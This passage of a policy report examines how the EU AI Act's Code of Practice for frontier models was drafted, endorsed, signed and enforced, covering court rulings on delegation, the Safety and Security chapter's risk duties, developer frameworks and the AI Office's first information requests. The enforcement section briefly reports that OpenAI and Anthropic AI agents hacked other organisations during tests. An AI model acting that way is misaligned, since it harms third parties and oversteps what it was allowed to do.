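| Amendment of the Act | None; Article 114 of the EU treaty | Council votes by qualified majority, together with the Parliament | The amendment fails |

The Commission can punish a developer for inadequate safety measures without a vote of member states, but it may need one to write a binding rule that defines "adequate" for everyone. This gives it an incentive to set standards through guidelines and individual cases, which leave developers less certain but give governments fewer chances to object.

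### Limits that no majority in a committee can remove

The Commission can use these instruments only within the limits of the AI Act, and the Act itself must stay within the treaties. Member states can ask the Court of Justice to annul a rule that exceeds these limits, even if they lost the vote on it.

Article 114, the Act's single-market basis, lets the EU regulate business only through laws that improve the single market, though those laws can also protect health. In 2000, in a case brought by Germany, the Court annulled an EU ban on most tobacco advertising because it covered advertising that had little to do with trade between member states.

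Safety rules for models on sale across Europe fit Article 114 fairly well, because different national tests for the same model would obstruct trade and a single European test would remove that obstacle. A rule on models that a developer trains and uses only in the United States would be harder to justify. The Future of Life Institute argues that the AI Act may cover a model sold only abroad if another company builds it into a product sold in the EU, but says this interpretation has to be confirmed in practice.

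National security, which the treaties leave to member states, also limits the Commission's power. But a government cannot exempt a commercial model merely by calling it important for security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on phone and internet data, the Court held that a national measure does not escape EU law just because its purpose is to protect national security. The Court distinguished between what governments do themselves and the duties they place on private companies. By analogy, the Commission probably could not regulate a secret model built for an intelligence service, but it could still regulate the version that the same developer sells to the public.

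EU law also limits the discretion of agencies outside the Commission. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged charges connected with a scheme to subsidise scrap metal. The High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, had handed much of the scheme to separate bodies in Brussels. The Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers that courts could review, but not broad discretion to make economic policy.

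The Court relaxed this approach in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency that oversees financial markets. A 2012 law allowed ESMA to restrict short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. The UK argued that this gave the agency too much power. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013), the Court's legal adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, agreed that the law should be annulled because he thought ESMA's emergency powers went beyond what Article 114 allows. He suggested using a different treaty article that requires unanimity, which would have given every government a veto over creating the power.

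The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. Its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) rests largely on the conditions that limited ESMA's discretion. ESMA could act only against certain threats to financial markets, only if national authorities had not dealt with them adequately, and only for limited periods. *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (Repasi, 2014) quotes the Court's finding that these powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". The Court also accepted that EU agencies can adopt rules of general application, because the treaties let courts review such rules.

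Commentators saw the judgment as favourable to EU agencies. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) argued that it made much of the EU's existing use of specialised agencies more legally secure. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) concluded that the Court had made the *Meroni* doctrine more flexible.

These two judgments have little effect on the AI Office today because it is part of the Commission. The treaties expressly allow legislators to give the Commission delegated and implementing powers, so a developer could not argue that the Act unlawfully handed the Commission's discretion to an outside body. Some supporters of stronger enforcement want a separate agency for digital rules. If the EU turned the Office into one, a developer could make that argument. Deciding whether a frontier developer's safeguards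 are "adequate" involves much more judgement than applying a tightly defined emergency power.

Legislators could reduce the legal risk by writing capability limits and required tests into the Act, but governments would then have to agree on the standards in the Council. They could also let the agency assess models and leave the final decision to the Commission, as they do for medicines, though this would make the agency somewhat less independent. An agency modelled fully on ESMA would give national authorities more power than they have now, because the heads of the national financial regulators vote on ESMA's main decisions.

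## How the Code of Practice was drafted

Thirteen outside experts wrote the Code of Practice, which is now the most detailed safety standard for developers of frontier models under the AI Act. The Act sets out the duties for models with systemic risk in a few lines, and the Code turns them into a procedure that a company can follow and the AI Office can check. No committee of member states voted on the wording, but the AI Board had to judge whether the finished Code was adequate, so governments had some role.

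### Who held the pen

The AI Office organised the drafting and, on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, invited companies, researchers, campaigners and others to take part. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office then selected chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. It looked for expertise, a lack of financial interest in the outcome, and a mix of genders and countries.

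Nine of the thirteen worked on the Safety and Security chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the 2026 letter urging the Commission to use its powers; Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 report on the Brussels effect; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Choosing these people gave the Commission influence over the Code before drafting began.

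The experts led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round of drafting. After each draft, participants could speak in working group meetings and comment in writing.

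| Date | Step | Written feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Initial consultation closes | 427 submissions |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 submissions |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 submissions |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, about three weeks late | Comments due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the Code passes | |
| 10 July 2025 | Final version | |
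| 1 August 2025 | Adequacy assessments | |

The experts had little time to deal with this feedback and published the second draft five weeks after the first. Participants then had until 15 January to respond, a period that included Christmas.

The final version of the Code came ten weeks after the deadline. But it was ready 23 days before 2 August 2025, so the Commission did not need to write binding common rules, which governments would have voted on in the AI Committee.

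The experts' independence also had limits. The AI Office coordinated the discussions throughout and held the unpublished Code in June 2025, according to *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content*, an update from STM, an association of academic publishers. Without the texts the Office and the experts exchanged that month, outsiders can't tell how much officials changed the Code.

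### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The final Code has twelve commitments. One on transparency and one on copyright apply to general-purpose models more widely. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the other ten, which apply only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce the risks of its models. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer reviews the framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks of one of its models are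 no longer acceptable.

Before releasing a model, the developer goes through a full risk assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose and writes scenarios of how each might cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model as well as other evidence such as incident records, forecasts and reviews of the training data.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
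4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

Every developer has to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other threats to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and work out which are systemic for their models.

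In the third step, the developer defines "risk tiers", mostly by what a model can do. For example, the lowest tier for biological weapons might cover models that explain published science no better than a textbook, and the next might cover models that can help a biology graduate fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. If tests put a new model in the second tier, the developer has to apply the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier. It may release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code does not fix the tiers or the acceptable level of risk, so two developers could reach different decisions about equally capable models and both follow the Code.

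The framework must also include the developer's estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The developer must also describe whether, and by what process, outside actors, "including governments", influence its decisions to proceed with a model. The AI Office can learn about government involvement through this requirement, which does not entitle any government to be involved.

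Other commitments cover security, reporting and responsibility within the company. Developers must protect unreleased model weights against theft, including by insiders. They must send the AI Office a report on each model, with the results of the risk assessment and their reasons for releasing it. They must also report serious incidents, with shorter deadlines for more severe ones. A developer has two days to send its first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

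Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and they allow for alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Companies that don't sign it may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. That assumption may already be out of date. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to narrow the scope of the duties. A detailed risk assessment that suits OpenAI or Google may be excessive for a small company whose model is years behind the frontier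 but required as much training compute.

### One duty, from the Act to the final text

Model evaluation is a good duty to trace through the drafts because it is the first safety duty in Article 55 and developers can't judge most risks without it. The Act requires standardised, state-of-the-art tests but doesn't specify when a developer must test, how thoroughly, or whether anyone outside the company must take part.

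| Text | What it adds on model evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Developers document the whole testing process and its results; the draft includes preliminary performance indicators |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Evaluations feed into a wider analysis of each risk; outside assessors examine a model before release unless it is sufficiently safe; the indicators are gone |
| Final version, July 2025 | Developers also run lighter tests at points they choose during development; outside evaluators test the model before release, with exceptions |

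The second draft concentrated on documentation. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes a duty to record the entire testing process and its results, including those of adversarial testing. The experts also drafted performance indicators that the AI Office could have used to measure compliance. By March, they had dropped the indicators and told participants not to expect them back. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

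The third draft included a separate commitment on outside assessment. Before releasing a model, a developer would obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, "including model evaluations", unless the model could be considered sufficiently safe. After release, the developer would help independent researchers look for further problems in the model.

The final version no longer has a separate commitment on outside assessment. The rule on assessment before release is in an appendix on model evaluations, and it requires a developer to have qualified outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment, or if it searches early and cannot find suitable evaluators. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

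This probably weakened the duty. An outsider who assesses systemic risk can question the company's scenarios, safeguards and decision to release. One who only evaluates the model may find that it can help design a virus, but has less opportunity to object that the company's definition of acceptable risk is too generous. The exemption for developers that cannot find evaluators may also be important, since few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks.

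In other respects, the final text is stricter or at least more precise. The third draft already required developers to start assessing risk during development. The final version also requires them to define trigger points for lighter tests, such as each doubling of training compute, and to justify their choice. If the results look worrying, the developer must investigate further or run the full assessment early. Testing during development matters because a model can be dangerous before its release if it is stolen or used inside the company. But the lighter tests do not have to meet the quality requirements in the appendix, so a developer could rely on quick automated checks for months.

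The final version also ties a developer's decisions more closely to its risk assessment. In the third draft, a developer committed to using the result of the assessment to "inform" its decision whether to proceed. In the final version, it must add safeguards and reassess the model if it finds the risks unacceptable.

The security provisions changed in a similar way to those on outside assessment. The third draft set a minimum of level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 is meant to stop well-resourced criminals but not the most capable states. The final text requires developers to set their own security goal, which must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. Both versions cover much the same attackers, but the final one leaves the AI Office without a fixed benchmark to hold companies to.

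### Who could talk to the drafters

Member states had regular contact with the experts drafting the Code, but little of it was about details. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that on 27 November 2024 the chairs presented the first draft to national experts from all 27 countries in the AI Board's steering group on general-purpose AI. The chairs spoke to the Board on 10 December, and the Commission planned another workshop with the steering group for late January.

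The minutes of the Board's next meeting, on 24 March 2025, show more clearly how much time governments spent on the Code. The European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) lists every member state except Romania as present. The Code's third draft was one of seven subjects under a single agenda item in a meeting that lasted less than seven hours. Members welcomed recent changes to the Code, but several asked for more consultation of member states and more time to respond. The Commission scheduled a technical briefing on the draft for 3 April, after the deadline for participants' written comments.

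The minutes do not link any opinion on the Code to a country. At the end of the meeting, the Board agreed that members who wanted their position recorded would have to say so when they spoke. A government could therefore oppose part of the Code in a Board meeting without any public record of it, so the lack of a recorded position is poor evidence of either support or opposition.

In addition to the general meetings, developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs during each drafting round, starting on 23 October 2024. The Commission justified this by calling them the Code's "main addressees", and promised to share the minutes with other participants. The argument is reasonable, since developers know which tests are feasible and would have to sign the Code for it to work. But they also had the strongest financial interest in weaker rules.

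The later contacts were less transparent. STM, which represents publishers and was mainly worried about copyright, reported that the AI Office was dealing bilaterally with developers to win their support while key parts of the text remained undisclosed. Its account fits the complaint by members of the Parliament that most developers had reportedly received the full final text before the Parliament did. Neither complaint shows what developers said in those talks or whether the experts changed anything as a result.

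The Parliament's main contact was a working group of members from two committees, who met the chairs on 11 December 2024. The next day its co-chair, Brando Benifei, said that certain measures had to be "clarified and strengthened", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. The secretariats of the two committees also asked to observe the AI Board. At its March meeting, the Board postponed its decision so that it could analyse the request further.

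Civil society groups could join the working groups and send written comments, but some that did so still felt ignored. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group that belonged to three of the four working groups, warned that the third draft had moved "further away from the spirit" of the Act on transparency and fundamental rights.

The US government had no formal role in the drafting but tried to influence it. In April 2025, according to press reports, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code and contacted several European governments.

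### Whose requests changed the text

Access and influence are easy to confuse, so Moravcsik's comparison of requests and outcomes is useful here too.

| Group | What it asked for | What the experts or the Commission did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member states in the AI Board | More consultation and more time | Held at least one more briefing; the minutes contain no requests for changes to the safety measures |
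| Technology industry bodies | Fewer burdens, including from outside risk assessments | Kept outside testing but narrowed it |
| Members of the Parliament | Compulsory assessment of risks to rights and democracy | Required developers to consider these risks |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | More public information about models | Kept most technical documentation available only on request |
| US government | No adoption of the Code as drafted | Published a revised Code and found it adequate |

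The change to the rules on outside assessment is the best evidence that industry had influence. *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a note on the third draft by the law firm Slaughter and May, reported that some technology industry bodies considered these assessments "burdensome". The experts narrowed them in the next version, but they may have had their own reasons, such as a shortage of qualified assessors. They also kept compulsory outside testing, which an industry in control of the process would presumably have removed.

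Different groups can claim the same text as a success. The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies and campaign groups. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, it says that the experts took up its advice on outside evaluations for some models and on a wider range of systemic risks. Industry bodies may have seen the same rule on outside evaluations as a partial victory because the previous draft went further.

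Members of the Parliament have a stronger claim to have influenced the Code on fundamental rights. They objected to the third draft, and the final version requires developers to consider risks to rights and democracy when they draw up their list of risks. Civil society groups had made similar objections, so the change may not be due to the Parliament alone. The requirement is also weaker than the one for the four risks named in the Code, which developers must always assess.

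Benifei seems to have seen the result as a compromise. According to Andrews, he thought that members of the Parliament had secured provisions on rights and that developers had won important concessions. Benifei and his fellow co-chair welcomed the final Code in July 2025, but other members complained that it had weakened parts of the risk assessment, so the Parliament had no single position.

The American letter is unlikely to have caused the changes in the third draft, because it came more than a month later. A press report from March 2025, *EU AI Act* (2025), had already described that draft as moving towards gentler guidance for large AI companies. The political climate could have had an earlier effect, since US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February. The EU's own priorities had also changed. Marcelin and Apraxine describe the tension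 between writing detailed rules for a law from the previous Commission's term and the new Commission's promise to cut red tape.

Member states' influence is the hardest to judge. They may have influenced the experts in the steering group or in private, and some governments had domestic developers to protect. But the published minutes record requests about the process, not the substance. On this evidence, the Commission's choice of experts and the developers' comments probably shaped the safety measures more than any instruction from a national government did.

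### What the AI Board endorsed

When the final Code appeared, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced that the member states and the Commission still had to endorse it. The AI Office and the AI Board published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025, 22 days after the final version and one day before the duties took effect. The 2026 amendment has since reworded Article 56(6), which governs these assessments.

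Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the Commission's opinion that the Code met the conditions in the Act and would help companies apply the Act properly. The Commission also reviewed the commitments on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, and said it would monitor the Code and might have to adapt it. According to BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025), the Commission noted that the Code had no formal performance indicators and encouraged exploring ways to measure results in later versions.

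The Board issued its own assessment. The European Commission's page about the Board lists the assessment among the "documents endorsed" and summarises the joint conclusion that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The page mentions no vote, no count of countries for or against, and no dissent.

The Board held its fourth meeting on 30 June 2025 and its fifth on 24 October. The final Code was published between the two meetings, so the Board probably approved its assessment of the Code in writing or at an extra meeting. In March it had made its decisions by consensus, which often means that nobody objects. A government that had doubts about the Code may have let the assessment pass.

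The assessment nevertheless counts as explicit backing, even if some members merely did not object, because the member states' representatives published a favourable opinion in the Board's name. Governments would now find it hard to argue that the Commission imposed the Code against their will.

But the Board found only that a company could use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A government could agree with this and still think that the Act requires too much, or that companies should not choose their own risk tiers. The Board's members are also mostly officials, and no minister had to defend the Code in a national parliament.

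The timing also makes the endorsement weaker evidence of support for the Code's content. The Board had about three weeks in July to assess the final text, and the duties were due to apply on 2 August whatever it decided. If it had found the Code inadequate, developers would have faced those duties without an agreed guide. Governments that wanted legal certainty for their companies therefore had a good reason to accept the Code even if they would have written it differently.

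The member states played a modest part in shaping the code's content, then explicitly backed it. This supports the view that a supranational regulator can develop a detailed standard without governments approving each measure. Since the Board did not reject the code, this does not show that the Commission could have relied on it if the Board had.

### The Code since August 2025

The EU does not appear to have revised the Code. In early December 2026, the Commission's page on the Board still listed only one assessment of the general-purpose Code, from August 2025. It also listed a newer assessment of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which the Commission and the Board found adequate in July 2026.

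The chairs and vice-chairs had asked for regular updates, for example every two years, and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. On a two-year schedule, the first would be due in July 2027. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, because its few experts were always working to urgent deadlines. They recommended creating a special unit for this and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

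The experts noted in the third draft that companies would have to sign any update to the Code, so a developer that disliked a stricter version could presumably refuse to sign it and try to show compliance by other means.

Meanwhile, developers and the AI Office are working out what the existing text means in practice. The companies that signed the Code meet the Office in a Signatory Taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed how to carry out specific measures on safety, security and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). These discussions can affect how thoroughly a company tests its models, but they don't produce a new code for the Board to assess.

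## Whether developers follow the standards voluntarily

Developers can decline to sign the Code of Practice and show the Commission in some other way that they meet the AI Act's duties, so the Code can become the common standard for frontier safety only if the leading developers sign it and follow it. Most have signed, but it is much harder to tell whether they follow it.

### Who signed and who refused

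The European Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April. Eight small organisations had disappeared from the list and one had joined, but no large developer had left.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and many signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no such models. The total number of signatories therefore matters less for frontier safety than the signatures of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

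Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final version appeared. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Meta had already claimed that the Commission's work on general-purpose models stifled innovation (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

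Kaplan had a point that the Code goes beyond the Act, at least on outside testing. The Act requires adversarial tests without specifying who must run them, while the Code normally requires outside evaluators. A company that objects to this can still meet the Act's duties in its own way, so Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't show that it rejects those duties.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. An industry association drew a similar line in July 2025. According to Andrews, it acknowledged that the final version had streamlined the safety measures but complained that parts of the copyright chapter had got worse. Safety may not have been the hardest part of the Code for companies to accept.

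No Chinese developer was on the first list or on the list of September 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai would have the same legal duties as other developers if they placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market. They mostly follow their own government, whose binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting give them a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

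### What outsiders can check

Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, so outsiders can't see most of what they do under the Code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks were still limited, partly because no standardised audits exist. It also cited a study finding that developers had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

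Researchers have mostly studied the frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

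The twelve companies' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have scored much higher using known methods. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

These figures don't measure compliance with the Code. The criteria resemble some of its provisions but come from elsewhere, and the researchers call them aspirational. The researchers graded what companies wrote, not what the companies did or whether it worked. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company that made detailed promises would score well even if it broke them. SaferAI, where the researchers work, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the twelve graded.

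The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assessed more than developers' frameworks. Seven reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The reviewers set their own weights and could not verify the companies' claims. Signing the Code is one of the indicators, so the index slightly favours signatories.

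| Developer | Position on the Code | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Grade for safety frameworks from the Future of Life Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Google signed | 20% | C |
| Meta | Refused | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Signed the Safety and Security chapter | 16% | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No published framework | D- |
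| Z.ai | Not signed | No published framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No published framework | F |
| Mistral | Signed | No published framework | F |

Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to its grade in the 2026 index. Mistral signed the whole Code and came last, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral had also promised to publish a framework, but it still hadn't done so by the time of the index. This doesn't prove that Mistral broke the Code, because it may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework.

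xAI is a more troubling case. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025, the month in which the Commission listed it as a signatory. Its model Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber capabilities. The 2026 reviewers found no procedure linking xAI's remaining thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. The Code requires such a link, so unless xAI has given the AI Office something better, it is probably not following the chapter it signed.

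The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index compared companies' practices with the Code more directly and concluded that they fell short. Its reviewers found that companies still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for adding safeguards. The 2026 edition repeated much of this criticism. It used evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, so it gives a fair picture of what developers did while compliance was voluntary.

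It isn't always clear what compliance would involve. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examined how to interpret the Code's commitment on who manages risk inside a company, more than a year after signatories began working with the text. Signatories have to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The report offers a checklist for this measure because, in its assessment, no other part of the commitment needs clarification more. The checklist is not binding, but it could influence what companies do without a vote by member states.

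### How much the Code changed

Even full compliance would be weak evidence of the regulator's power if the Code mostly records what leading companies already did. Several of its main elements predate it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that companies began to publish frontier safety policies in September 2023 and counted twelve companies that had them. A 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, described the Code's frameworks as a new name for these policies and its model reports as basically the "system cards" that companies already published about their models.

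OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, also presents the company's work under the Code as a continuation of its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, and of its existing testing and system cards. The dates support much of this account, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying that it was responsible all along.

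Changes that came after the Code are more informative. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the frameworks then in force:

- OpenAI's to April 2025 and Anthropic's to May 2025, before the final Code;
- Meta's to 14 July 2025, four days after the Code appeared and four days before Meta refused to sign it;
- xAI's to August and Google DeepMind's to September 2025.

These dates are inconclusive because companies had been reading drafts of the Code since November 2024. A framework from April 2025 may have influenced the Code, anticipated it, or both.

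The change most likely to have been caused by the Code is in the treatment of harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. Stelling and colleagues looked for four risk areas, nearly the same as the Code's, and found that only Google DeepMind's framework covered them all. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore left out at least one. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law. It covers the same four risks as the Code: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

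Decision-making inside companies seems to have changed less. Stelling and colleagues had found the widest gap in governance, where the median framework scored 20% and the best provisions already in use would together have scored 75%. In 2026 the reviewers still couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives, and they found no audit of its framework. A company gives up much more by letting someone delay a profitable model than by adding a risk to a document, and a voluntary code may not be enough to make companies give anyone that power.

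Some companies weakened their commitments after signing. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers, and some made their response depend on what competitors do. The Code doesn't clearly prevent this, because a signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and could loosen them when a rival moves ahead.

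A model that a developer delayed, altered or withheld because of the Code would be stronger evidence of voluntary compliance than any document. Meta decided in July 2024 to keep a multimodal model out of the EU, but that was a year before the final Code. In June 2026 the US government, not the Commission, halted the release of an Anthropic model. According to the 2026 index, the Commerce Department cited national security and used an export-control directive, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. None of these cases shows a developer changing a model to meet the Code.

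### Other reasons to comply

American state law is the most serious rival explanation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The 2026 index also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws with relevant duties.

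One document can satisfy several of these laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. OpenAI's governance framework also addresses both EU and California rules. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before the California law took effect and eight months before the Commission could impose fines. The timing suggests the California law prompted it.

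Harmful manipulation helps to separate the EU's influence from California's. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, and loss of control, but doesn't mention manipulation. OpenAI's decision to include it therefore suggests EU influence, although general concern about manipulation could also explain the decision. A better test would be a developer that is large enough for the California law to apply but sells nothing in Europe. If its framework looked like those of the Code's signatories, the EU would deserve less of the credit.

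Customers may also want a supplier that has signed the Code. European businesses that build products on a model need documentation from its developer to meet their own obligations, and OpenAI maintains a guide to the AI Act for them. Many signatories, including IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow, sell mainly to other businesses, while Meta, which did not sign, earns most of its money from advertising. This fits the explanation, but Google signed even though it also depends heavily on advertising. Contracts that required suppliers to follow the Code would be much better evidence, particularly if developers changed their testing after customers asked them to.

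Fear of fines probably influenced many of the signatures. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The law firm William Fry questioned how voluntary the Code was, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. Its lawyers noted that the Commission could treat a signatory that fell short during the first year as acting in good faith and help it comply, whereas fines became possible from August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that signatories also gained a place in the Signatory Taskforce, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined by its first meeting in January 2026.

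Under this explanation, unlike the others, the Commission deserves some of the credit, but compliance is not fully voluntary. If companies signed the Code because a binding law backed it, they were responding to powers that member states approved in 2024, and their signatures don't show that a regulator without such powers could have persuaded them to sign.

The promises made in Seoul are a rough comparison, because no regulator could fine a company for breaking them. By December 2025, twenty companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and twelve had done so. A similar count for the Code would show how many signatories with systemic-risk models sent the AI Office a framework on time, but only the Office has the figures.

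Changes in companies' behaviour since enforcement began in August 2026 should help to show how much fines matter. Companies that were already doing everything in the Code should have changed little. If companies added outside evaluators or gave auditors more authority soon after enforcement began, the threat of fines would be the more likely cause, especially if the same companies changed nothing when the California law took effect. The AI Office's first requests for information, in August 2026, are an early opportunity to look for such changes because, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying in another way.

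The AI Office is in the best position to compare these explanations because it should have the signatories' unredacted frameworks and model reports. It could compare successive versions of these documents with what the same companies publish for California, and look for tests or safeguards that they added only after assessing a model under the Code. Publishing the combined results would let outsiders judge how much the Code has changed companies' practices without exposing any company's secrets.

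## How enforcement has worked since August 2026

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had demanded information from developers of general-purpose models but had not fined anyone or opened formal proceedings. It sent questions to more than 30 companies in August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October because their AI agents had hacked other organisations during tests. The Commission did not need a vote of member states for any of this. A national authority has to act only if a developer refuses to pay a fine.

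### From a suspicion to a collected fine

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, and outside researchers find that the model can plan attacks on power grids. The developer has tested the model and considers the risk acceptable.

The scientific panel can alert the AI Office under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. At least 31 of its 60 experts would have to support the alert. Companies that build on the model can also complain to the Office, and people who work with the developer can use a confidential whistleblower tool, which the Office launched when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

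The Office would probably start by talking to the developer. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. In this case the Commission would presumably ask for the test results and the developer's reasons for accepting the risk.

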